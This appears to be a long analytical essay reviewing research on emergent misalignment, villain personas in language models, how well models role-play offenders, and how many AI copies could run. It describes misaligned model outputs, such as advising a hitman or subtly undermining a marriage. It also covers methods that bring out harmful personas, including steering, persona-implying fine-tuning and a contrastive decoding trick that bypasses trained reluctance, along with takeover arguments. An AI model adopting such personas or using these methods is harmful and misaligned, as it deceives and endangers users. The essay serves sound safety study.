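They first made the models misaligned by fine-tuning each one on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security. They fine-tuned a second copy on sound advice in the same field. Every copy then answered each of the eight standard questions 30 times. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35.00% of the time, depending on the model and the field. For the copies trained on sound advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

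They then compared the features of the two copies. Most features that changed had no obvious connection to good or bad conduct. Among the rest, harmful advice had strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy, crisis support and the assistant's own identity.

Vetter and colleagues selected 126 promising features across the four models and strengthened them one at a time in the well-behaved copies, without any harmful training. Strengthening 25 of them produced misaligned answers. The table compares the strongest feature in each model with the effect of fine-tuning. For the steering results, they allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent.

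| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers from strengthening one feature | Label of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.42–35.00% | 62.08% | Harmful Jailbreak Persona |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.67–27.50% | 35.00% | Prescriptive Gender Morality |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92–27.08% | 24.58% | Propagandistic Praise |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.74–26.67% | 16.25% | Machiavellian Strategist |

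The 62.08% is striking because the only change was to the strength of one feature already in the model. But it was the best result from a long search, and most of the selected features had little or no effect. In the three smaller models, the selected features averaged only 2.22% to 4.63%, even at their most effective strengths. Still, randomly chosen features averaged 0.20% or less, so the effect is not simply a result of altering a model's internals.

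The strongest feature fits the objection from the worst humans poorly, because it produces the evil AI of jailbreak prompts rather than a copy of any human criminal. It is normally active when users try to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Strengthening it made Gemma 3 describe itself as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes with a note that the plans were hypothetical. The strategist in Qwen and the propagandist in Llama are closer to human types, but their effects were much smaller.

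To find out where the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages for the villain features were about dark fictional characters, domination, coercive control and submission. They included first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defense. Across all the features, most of the top pages were opinionated blog posts on political or moral subjects and fans' descriptions of fictional characters.

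This evidence suggests what kind of text is involved but does not prove that the features came from it. The companies that made the four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection of web pages instead. They also did not test whether removing such pages from the original training data would remove the features. If the attribution is roughly correct, though, much of what models learn about villains comes from people who write about them, few of whom are villains themselves.

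### Why human-written villainy failed and synthetic villainy worked

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the pages themselves. For each of three features, they took the 50,000 pages on which the feature was most active, filtered them for quality and harmful content, and had a language model write a question that each page could plausibly answer. They kept the 1,000 best question-and-page pairs. In one version, another model tidied up each page but preserved its content, tone and meaning.

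These human-written texts did not produce coherent misalignment. Gemma 3 had the highest rate, 4.58%, and 32.08% of its answers were incoherent. The raw pages were even less effective, because the models began to answer in the style of web pages.

The result changed when GPT-4o mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. With 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 reached 10.42%, and 9.58% of its answers were incoherent. Pairs that came from Gemma 3's villain pages also worked on Gemma 2, which reached 10.83%.

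Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that fine-tuning binds a persona from the original training to the assistant role rather than teaching the model a new one. A synthetic answer would do this efficiently because it looks like something the assistant would write. A blog post about a tyrant would teach the model how such blog posts go, but it would be little evidence that the assistant is a tyrant.

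The interpretation fits the steering results, which depend on the persona existing before the harmful training. It also fits the o3-mini experiment, where a score alone was enough. But the comparison between human and synthetic text changed both the format of the answers and who wrote them, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which one matters. The obvious missing test is to have people write villainous answers to ordinary questions.

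The content of the pages also explains only part of the effect. When Vetter and colleagues made synthetic pairs from randomly chosen pages, the rate for Gemma 3 was 3.96%, compared with 10.42% for the villain pages under the same training settings. For Gemma 2, the rates were 3.75% and 6.25%, so random pages produced more than half of that effect. Something about training on machine-written answers seems to make the assistant less restrained, even without villains.

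If the binding account is correct, the failure of the human-written pages is not reassuring about imitators, even though their demonstrators are also human. The experiment tested whether villainous text changes an assistant's character, but a base model has no assistant role to bind a persona to and continues in whatever voice the user starts.

### Harmless facts that point to a notorious person

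Harmless training examples can also call up a harmful character. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each detail is harmless and fits many other people, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated bird names behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists such "persona-implying facts" among several kinds of innocuous data that can cause emergent misalignment.

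This result is the closest match to the Bayesian account of conditioning. If each detail made Hitler only 1.25 times as likely relative to everybody else, 90 independent details would multiply the odds by about 500 million. The result is also a problem for anyone who screens training data one example at a time, because no single example looks suspicious.

However, Hitler is unusually easy to call up because so much has been written about him. A few details can identify him, and the model has plenty of material to fill in the rest. A competent fraudster who has never been caught has no comparable biography. The experiment shows that a model can infer a notorious person from hints, but it is weaker evidence about obscure offenders, who make up most of the harmful population.

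### Two rival accounts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of evil personas obscures the simpler fact that training spreads to similar questions. They took 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots and used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how close each question was to the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, questions farther from the examples tended to get less evil answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average.

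Li and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models they had told to be evil. On average, the prompted models did not become less evil on distant questions. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

This is a good argument against a single villain who takes over the whole model, but a weaker one against personas in general. Training might tie a persona to certain kinds of question, and its influence would then also fade with distance. The contrast also didn't appear in every model. In Olmo 3.1, one of the four models compared, the prompted villain faded with distance (−0.66) about as much as the fine-tuned one (−0.65).

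Other results also suggest that there are several harmful characters. Li and colleagues found high similarity between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but almost none between either of those and models trained on insecure code. This contrasts with an earlier report by Soligo and colleagues, from 2025, that models misaligned by different datasets share a common internal direction. Wang and colleagues observed differences in behavior too, with code-trained models more inclined to talk about control and violations of privacy, and advice-trained models tending to give users harmful recommendations.

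For deliberate misuse, the more important result is that prompts alone could make open-weight models give evil answers, without any fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers of models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average evil score of 27.68. Models instructed to act evil averaged 49.94, and models shown eight examples of evil answers, without that instruction, averaged 17.46. Commercial systems may resist such instructions better.

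Costa and Vicente (2026) raise a different challenge in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play any character. They had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 people, including a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and repeated every question ten times.

After training on insecure code, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the rating scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent, with Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency falling by an average of 75% across the four models. Training on secure code had similar but smaller effects. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and reduced consistency by 60%, so much of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

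They also looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, while it prepared to play 1,000 characters. After insecure-code training, the characters differed from one another along fewer dimensions. The effect was clearest in the final layer, where the effective number of dimensions was 10.5% lower than in the original model. That drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after secure-code training, but the difference averaged only half a percentage point across all 94 layers. There was only one training run per condition, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

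Their most interesting evidence comes from a questionnaire about values. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the misaligned models, answering without an assigned character, rated nearly everything highly, which does not look like a villain's profile. But a manipulative character might claim to care about others, so the questionnaire cannot settle whether these models had taken on a harmful one.

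Costa and Vicente accept that training may both shift the assistant toward a darker character and blur the characters. To the extent that blurring occurs, emergently misaligned models are a poor guide to what a good imitator could do. A con artist has to keep one story straight for weeks, which a model with unstable characters would struggle to do. Prompting does not alter the network, so it avoids this damage.

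### How far the rates can be trusted

Nearly all of these rates come from a short list of questions and an automated judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that such results often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. They point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10.

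Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers under different rules. The rate of misaligned answers in one kind of experiment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a borderline score counted as misaligned. For one model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 out of 100 did not count and 42.00% if it did. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score, instead of taking its most likely score, gave 32.71% under either rule.

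They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that was odd but harmless. It gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and in 4.52% after training on correct answers with a scatological theme. Another group had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately insecure code. Some emergent misalignment may therefore occur because unfamiliar data weakens safety training in general, rather than because the training calls up a harmful character.

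These criticisms affect some results much more than others. The 10.42% that Vetter and colleagues obtained from synthetic pairs is not far above the rates for innocent data, and a different judge might have moved it by several points. Their comparison with random pages is more trustworthy because the same judge scored both. The 62.08% from a single feature and the difference between 20% and zero in the original experiment are too large for changes in scoring to explain.

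Gupta and colleagues distinguish three things a study can establish: what a model does in a given test, whether this has harmful effects in realistic use, and what causes it. The steering experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Vetter and colleagues provide evidence of a cause, because changing a feature changed the behavior in both directions. The label "toxic persona" implies that the feature represents a person, which these experiments don't show. The researchers chose the label by looking at the texts on which the feature was most active.

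Domingues and colleagues ran a broader test, with 3,202 items instead of the short list, and confirmed that the effect is real but uneven. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, each as a share of how much worse the original model could have scored. The average shift per model ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models shifted least. Newer models might be more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method didn't reach much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

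### From answers to acts

The experiments support the first two steps of the objection, that language models represent harmful characters and that modest training, steering or prompting can bring them out. They provide much less evidence on the third step, whether the copy can do what the original could.

Most of the tests score models on harmful statements, and a model can be rated extremely misaligned for recommending a bank robbery to someone who needs money, even if the advice wouldn't help a competent robber. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause practical harm. They found that the insecure-code models behaved worse on a benchmark of ethical choices in social situations and were more willing to deceive, but none of the experiments had a misaligned model deceive a real person or carry out a crime.

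Domingues and colleagues found that deception increased in every model, although it was already common before the fine-tuning. Misbehavior involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons shifted least, by at most 0.176 and by less than 0.1 in seven of the eight models. Giving a model a nastier character does not give it a weapons scientist's knowledge, and refusals in this area may also be harder to weaken.

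The insecure code itself is the clearest example in any of these experiments of output that could do real harm, because it could expose a company to attack. GPT-4o learned to write such code from 6,000 examples that Betley and colleagues showed it, not by taking on a villain's personality.

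## How rare such people are, and how well models copy them

A dangerous character is of little use to a criminal if the model that plays it has learned almost nothing from dangerous people. This is the usual reply to the objection from the worst humans, and its strongest form has three parts:

1. Very few people would commit the worst crimes.
2. Those few leave little writing, and what they leave reveals little about how they worked.
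3. A model that has read so little by a kind of person can produce only a poor copy.

The first two parts multiply. Suppose one author in a million would attempt mass murder, and such authors publish a tenth as much as everybody else. A corpus of 500 million documents, the size Minder and colleagues used, would then contain about 50 by such authors, mostly about something other than murder.

### How few people would do it

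Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and habitual deceit. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how it is defined. The standard instrument is the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a clinician scores 20 items using an interview and case files. A total of at least 30 out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Studies that used this checklist or a version of it gave a combined rate of 1.2%, compared with 5.4% for other instruments, most of them questionnaires.

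Neither figure measures how many people are dangerous. Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, held that some psychopaths never commit a crime and that many criminals are not psychopaths. Data on killers support the second claim, since only 27.8% of homicide offenders are psychopaths by the checklist.

Most psychopaths do not kill anybody either. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, cite a figure of half a million homicides worldwide in 2000, roughly one for every 12,000 people. If 1.2% of people are psychopaths and they commit 27.8% of homicides, then about one psychopath in 500 kills somebody in a given year. The estimate is crude because it combines data from different countries and years, and because the confidence interval for the 1.2% extends down to zero.

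For the Swedish study, Falk and colleagues searched the 1973 to 2004 court records of 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They found that 3.9% had at least one conviction for a violent crime, a category that included threats and arson but not sexual offenses. The 1.0% of the whole group with three or more such convictions accounted for 63.2% of all violent crime convictions, and the 0.1% with eleven or more accounted for 19.8%.

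Even people with eleven violent convictions are poor proxies for a mass murderer. Hospitals had diagnosed a substance use disorder in 59.7% of them, compared with 1.6% of people without violent convictions, which suggests drunken or drug-fueled assaults more than careful plots. An imitator that only writes cannot physically assault anyone, so it could not do most of what these people do.

Nobody has a reliable count of active terrorists, partly because governments disagree about who is one. The table assumes 200,000 worldwide, a round number for illustration. Fewer than that would plan a massacre, because many members of armed groups cook or guard checkpoints. The mass murder figure is also an assumption, and the homicide figure assumes a different killer for every killing. The last column shows how many documents each group would contribute to a corpus of 500 million documents if its members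 wrote as much as everyone else.

| Kind of person | Share of people | One in | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath, all instruments | 4.5% | 22 | 22.5 million |
| Any violent conviction (Sweden) | 3.9% | 26 | 19.6 million |
| Psychopath, Hare checklist | 1.2% | 83 | 6 million |
| Three or more violent convictions (Sweden) | 1.0% | 98 | 5.1 million |
| Eleven or more violent convictions (Sweden) | 0.12% | 850 | 590,000 |
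| Killed somebody in 2000 (worldwide) | 0.008% | 12,000 | 41,000 |
| Active terrorist (assumed) | 0.0025% | 40,000 | 12,500 |
| Would attempt mass murder (assumed) | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 500 |

The number of people who qualify as psychopaths on the checklist is 12,000 times the assumed number of mass murderers. Mass murder is so much rarer because it requires several uncommon things at once. The killer has to want many strangers dead, accept probable capture or death, and stick to a plan for months without revealing it. Callousness makes some of this easier but doesn't provide a motive. Some people who aren't psychopaths also join massacres, out of obedience or conviction.

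The first part of the reply is therefore right about the worst crimes, though not about ordinary ones. But a few well-chosen sentences of context can make up for even the smallest share in the table. Rarity can stop a deliberate user only if it means the model has learned too little about such people to imitate them, which depends on what they write.

### What offenders write, and what others write about them

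In a language model's mixture of people, someone who writes ten times as much as average has ten times the weight. Persistent violent offenders probably write less than average. In the Swedish data, 8.6% of people with eleven or more convictions had at least one missing grade at the end of compulsory school, usually a sign of serious truancy, compared with 1.0% of people without violent convictions.

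Callous people in general may write more than average. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton. The ten British occupations whose members had the most psychopathic traits included chief executives, lawyers, people in radio and television, salespeople and journalists. Many people in these jobs write for a living. But the survey relied on self-reports, and ruthlessness at work is far less extreme than murder.

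Scam messages are probably the most plentiful kind of writing that offenders produce while committing a crime. A swindler sends the same letter to thousands of people, and some of them post it online as a warning. These posts are a biased sample, because people only post the scams they recognize. They also tend to include the opening letter but not the weeks of correspondence that persuade a victim to hand over their savings, so a model trained on them learns what a scam looks like much better than what makes one work.

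Private correspondence is rarer. The Pile, an open training collection from 2020, includes emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Most of these people were never accused of a crime, and most of the messages are routine office business, including many from the employees who were guilty. Manifestos have a different limitation. Attackers write them to justify an attack, and dwell on grievances more than on methods.

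Much more text is about offenders than by them. In the corpus that Minder and colleagues used, the classifier rated 5.5% of tokens harmful, which is about 2,200 times the assumed share of terrorists in the population. Unless terrorists write vastly more than other people, nearly all of that text was written by others, including ordinary people being hateful.

Writing about offenders is often a good source for their methods, although defenders of the reply from rarity tend to treat it as a poor substitute for writing by them. A court judgment in a fraud case, for example, can describe the whole scheme in order, including what the victims believed and when they became suspicious, which the scam letter leaves out. The defenders may be right about character, since novelists and reporters exaggerate. The earlier finding that human-written pages about villains failed to make an assistant malicious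 does not count against the point about methods, because that experiment tested the assistant's character and not its knowledge.

Court records have a large gap because they cover only the offenders who got caught. A model trained on them learns a good deal about methods that eventually failed. The most competent fraudsters and plotters are missing, so anything a model produces about what they did differently is guesswork.

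### Whether share or absolute count matters

Whether a model can learn from 500 documents depends partly on whether it needs examples to make up a certain share of its training text or only needs a certain number of them.

A pattern's share of the training data should affect whether a model learns it. Training lowers a model's average prediction error, which we can measure in nats per token. If a pattern occurs in a fraction *f* of all tokens, and learning it lowers the error on each of those tokens by *g* nats, then it lowers the average error by *f* × *g*. For a pattern that occurs in one token per million and lowers the error by one nat each time, the average falls by a millionth of a nat. A small model can learn only a limited number of patterns, and training favors those that lower the average error most, so a small model would probably not learn this one.

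Larger models have room to learn patterns that improve their predictions only slightly. Whether they learn such a pattern depends mainly on the number of examples in the data. In 2025 experiments, a near-constant number of planted documents could alter models of quite different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text.

If the number of offenders' documents matters, rather than their share of the corpus, then adding harmless text doesn't help. Doubling the corpus with recipes and sports reports halves the offenders' share but leaves all their documents in place. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn from those documents would have to find and delete them.

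However, a model learns only one simple habit from planted documents, and the people who plant them make all the copies agree. The 500 documents in the table's last row would total about half a million tokens at that corpus's average length, or roughly four novels. They would come from hundreds of people with different grievances and plans, and perhaps a handful of the documents would contain anything practical. That much text is plenty for learning a tone of voice, but very little for learning how to do something difficult that each author describes differently or not at all.

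### How sampling removes the extremes

A simulated population can lose its extremes even when the model has learned them well, because developers rarely sample tokens from the model's exact probabilities. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025), for example, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 to generate text. Temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling, which makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely tokens rarer when *T* is below 1. Top-p then discards all but the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 95%.

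Suppose a single token decides whether a simulated person is an extremist, and the extremist's token has a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 0.7, this falls to about one in 370 million, and with top-p at 0.95, the token never appears. A researcher who simulated a million survey respondents this way would find no extremists and might conclude that the model had never learned about any.

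These settings reduce accidents but can make deliberate misuse easier. If the context has already raised the extremist's share to 77%, the same temperature raises it to 85%, because sharpening favors whatever is already most likely. Real cases are less simple, since a character usually emerges over many tokens and no single token is decisive.

Later training can reduce variety too. Maiya and colleagues trained three small assistant models from different companies to have a loving character. The average rank correlation between the models' preferences among about 150 personality traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. A simulated population that draws on assistants like these may therefore be more uniform than the base models' mixture, and be weak evidence of what those base models contain.

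### How well models play villains

Tests of role-play give some support to the third part of the reply, that models copy such people badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a character profile and a scene, told them to respond as an expert actor would, and measured how faithfully they kept to the character. The test used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*.

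The score for each performance was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the penalties for inconsistencies, each rated from 1 to 5 by a language model, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The decline appeared in nearly every model, but it is small. Paragons scored 0.59 points higher than villains, and one additional minor inconsistency lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6. A model makes about one more small mistake when it plays a villain than when it plays a paragon, so it copies villains almost as well.

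The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of the equally scheming king Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she openly insulted him and he threatened her physically. GLM-4.6, which had the highest score for villains at 2.96, wrote a tense conversation in which Maeve probed for weakness and Erawan parried. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with shallow aggression. The same mistake would ruin a real fraud, because victims don't send money to someone who is openly hostile to them.

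Rarity does not explain the pattern of scores well. In the collection of scenes that supplied the characters, only 2.6% were villains, but 27.5% were egoists and 23.6% were paragons. If fiction in general has similar proportions, models were trained on at least as much text about egoists as about paragons, yet they played egoists much worse. Villains were about ten times rarer than egoists, but their scores were only 0.09 lower.

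Yi and colleagues blame safety training instead. They point out that the models lost the most points on traits that conflict with it, such as hypocrisy and deceit, and that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked tenth or lower for villains despite ranking near the top for general conversation. The evidence from traits is weaker than it seems, because loyalty had an average penalty of 3.43 even among paragons, higher than cruelty (3.33) or manipulativeness (3.39) among villains. No developer trains models to avoid loyalty, so some traits may simply be hard to act.

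### Missing knowledge or trained reluctance

If models play villains badly because their initial training data contains too little about such people, a pure imitator would have the same weakness, but not if the cause is later training.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the two in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, 109 from well-known films, series and animations and 102 newly invented. Of the 211, 105 were immoral. Five open models then played the characters in interviews and in 18-turn scenes with three characters.

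Prior exposure to a character made almost no difference to how well a model played it. In interviews, where scores averaged about 4.5, famous characters scored at most 0.07 points higher than invented ones. In the longer scenes, invented characters scored slightly higher, but the difference was significant for only one model. Immoral characters scored lower throughout, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in interviews. Scene averages ran from about 19 to 45, and scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.89 to 9.22 points lower.

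Given a profile of around 600 words, a model played somebody who appears nowhere in its training data about as well as it plays a celebrity. This weakens the argument that a model will copy people poorly if it has seen little text about them. Jun and colleagues caution that the result holds only when the profile is rich, and familiarity may matter more when it is sketchy. The unknown characters were also invented by a language model, so they were probably close to what other language models would predict, and a real offender could be stranger.

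The most useful experiment compared two versions of Olmo 3.1 32B. Developers had trained the first to follow instructions by imitating good answers. They had trained the second further on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization. The table shows how faithfully each version played its characters in the scenes.

| Version of Olmo 3.1 32B | Moral characters | Immoral characters | Gap |
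|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

Before preference training, the gap in fidelity between moral and immoral characters was not statistically significant. The training then nearly halved the model's fidelity when playing immoral characters and slightly improved it for moral ones. Training on which answers people prefer is very unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about how bad people behave. More probably, it made the model less likely to use what it had learned.

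A second experiment supports this. Jun and colleagues ran the model twice at each step, once with the full profile and once with a version that left out the immoral parts. They then chose the next token by the adjusted score

z = z₁ + α(z₁ − z₂)

where z₁ is the token's log-probability with the full profile, z₂ is its log-probability with the cleaned profile, and α is 1. If the immoral parts make a token four times as likely, the method multiplies its probability by another four before rescaling. Nothing about this adds knowledge to the model. It nevertheless raised the fidelity of Qwen3-8B's immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38, slightly above that of its moral characters, and Mistral Small's from 15.78 to 24.38. An instruction to stay in character did much less for Qwen3-8B's immoral characters.

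So a large part of the weakness comes from training that discourages models from playing villains, and the benchmarks probably underestimate how well a pure imitator would do it. Jun and colleagues do not think that training explains all of the weakness. Profiles of immoral people contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write convincingly however a model is trained. Also, the version of Olmo from before preference training is not a base model.

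General ability also seems to matter a good deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 35.60 in the mostly immoral scenes, higher than Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3.1 or Mistral Small averaged in the mostly moral ones, so a more capable model can more than make up for the fidelity it loses through reluctance. Yi and colleagues found that a model's rank for general conversation was a poor predictor of how well it played villains, but they compared leading models of 2025 that were fairly close in ability.

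None of this measures danger directly. Even with the adjusted scores, an automatic safety filter flagged less than 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines. A character can be wicked within a story without telling the reader anything useful for doing harm. But the lines came from models talking to one another, with no user steering the conversation toward real harm. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict between faithful role-play and safety to the combination of villainous characters and risky requests from users.

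### Cartoon villains and quiet ones

The villains that researchers have produced by other methods are often ridiculous. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes samples from a model steered toward evil. The model continued an opening about a person who finds a flaw in a system with a man who longs to wreak havoc on the whole world and is one button away from absolute power. It continued another, about a man named Alex who wants revenge, by calling him a perfect psychopath who tortures and murders for fun. Both samples scored above 90 out of 100 for evil and about 88 for coherence.

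Cleckley's psychopaths are almost the opposite: they are superficially charming and seem normal. The model's psychopath resembles one from a bad thriller, and a person who behaved like Alex would have little success as a con artist. This fits the idea that models learn about villains largely from what other people write about them.

But much of the exaggeration may come from how the character is produced. Maiya and colleagues note that evil personas produced by steering or by training on insecure code tend to resemble cartoon villains. To produce a subtler one, they wrote about ten first-person sentences describing an assistant that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. They had a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer questions in that character, then trained three small models to favor its answers over their own. Each small model then generated 12,000 reflections and conversations in character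 and was trained on these too.

Two replies to a person with an unhappy marriage show the difference. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code suggested hiring a hitman and called it self-care. Maiya's Llama 3.1 8B said that people sometimes stay married out of habit and asked what felt most suffocating. The second reply would be more effective at wrecking the marriage because a friend might say the same thing. Maiya and colleagues call this comparison anecdotal, and all three of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

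The malicious Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while Qwen 2.5 7B's barely changed. The drop may not reflect a real loss of ability, since the character is supposed to give subtly wrong answers.

No manipulator supplied any text for this training. The researchers described a rare aim in a few sentences, and the models combined it with skills they had learned from everybody, such as sounding sympathetic and asking good questions. This is the most serious weakness in the reply that such people are rare. Swindlers' lies are rare, but swindlers spend most of their working day being friendly, answering promptly and explaining things clearly, all of which a model can learn from honest people.

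The reply still holds where the skills needed to cause the harm are as rare as the desire to cause it. Ten sentences about a poisoner's character contain no chemistry, and if nothing in the training text explains how to make the poison, a model won't learn how by imitating the poisoner's malice.

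## What changes when one imitated person becomes many copies

Copies of an offender could do more harm than the original person, either because of their number or because they are free of a constraint that limits the original.

### Which limits a copy escapes

At least five things limit what a single offender can do, and an imitator escapes only some of them.

| Limit on a human offender | What becomes of it in an imitator |
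|---|---|
| One body | Can act in many places at once, but has no hands |
| Limited hours | Lost |
| Limited skill | Mostly inherited |
| Need for helpers | Lost for work at a keyboard, kept for physical work |
| Fear of capture | Only the outward signs remain |

An imitator can write to victims in a thousand towns at once, but it needs people to pick up parcels or mix chemicals. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, doubts in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the lack of a body matters much, because people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. But he is writing about AI far more capable than people, and someone willing to forward a parcel for a stranger may still go to the police if the job involves poison.

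Copies don't need rest. One may write that it is exhausted, as the people it imitates did, but the next run can start immediately. Copying doesn't add skill, so a faithful copy of a clumsy forger will be just as clumsy. Copies can also do each other's paperwork and vouch for each other to a victim, but they can't replace the soldiers an autocrat needs.

Fear of capture still deters a copy to some extent, even though nobody can jail it. A model that has learned from nervous people reproduces their hesitation, so a copy of a thief may abandon a theft at the point where the thief would have. But the hesitation depends on the context, which a user can change by writing that the police have closed the case. The user can also discard the copies that back out and continue with the rest, which leaves the user's own fear of prison as the remaining deterrent.

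### Ordinary runs at human rates

Suppose that one person in a million is a serious offender of some kind, and that such a person makes one serious attempt per 1,000 days. Suppose also that a model imitates the population faithfully, and that people use it for a billion runs a day, each doing a day's work. The expected number of attempts is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 1 per day

The world's eight billion people make about eight attempts a day at the same rate. The model increases both the world's labor and its crime by one-eighth, as another billion people would.

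Unprompted imitation at human rates therefore adds offenders only in proportion to the labor it adds. The objection that the worst human behavior is already catastrophic has to rely on users who deliberately select offenders, the copying of one offender many times, or the loss of a limit that restrains humans. The last could matter a good deal, because human crime rates come from people who expect punishment. If copies without that fear made attempts ten times as often, the billion runs would produce ten attempts a day, more than the whole human population produces.

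Current hardware also seems unable to support anywhere near a billion runs of a day's work. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, made an early argument from such numbers. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running it would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared that many copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

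Karnofsky argued that such a population could defeat humanity even if no copy were smarter than a person. But he assumed that the copies would coordinate against humanity and left the reasons for later. If the copies imitate people faithfully, this is the assumption that most needs defending, because several hundred million people drawn at random would not agree to overthrow everyone else.

Later estimates start from existing hardware. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and divided this by the number of tokens in a person's working day. The result depends heavily on how one measures a working day in tokens. Human thinking speed implies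 80 million workers, while the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for programming tasks of known length implies 2.4 to 24 million. The estimate covers only tasks the models can do.

AI developers have more computing power now than they did then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together had the computing power of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If half of this ran models for users, as at OpenAI, and each chip supported as many workers as in the earlier estimate, the five could run about 45 million workers. At the crime rates assumed above, those workers would make one serious attempt every 22 days, and humans would make about 180 in that time. But the number of AI workers that developers can run is rising quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to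 run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

### Rates too low for a test to catch

Developers don't know the rates for real models, and ordinary testing can't measure very low rates. Suppose a model has a one in ten million chance of doing something terrible in response to any given message. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day in late 2025, which would mean about 400 such responses a day. A test with 1,000 messages would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding even one.

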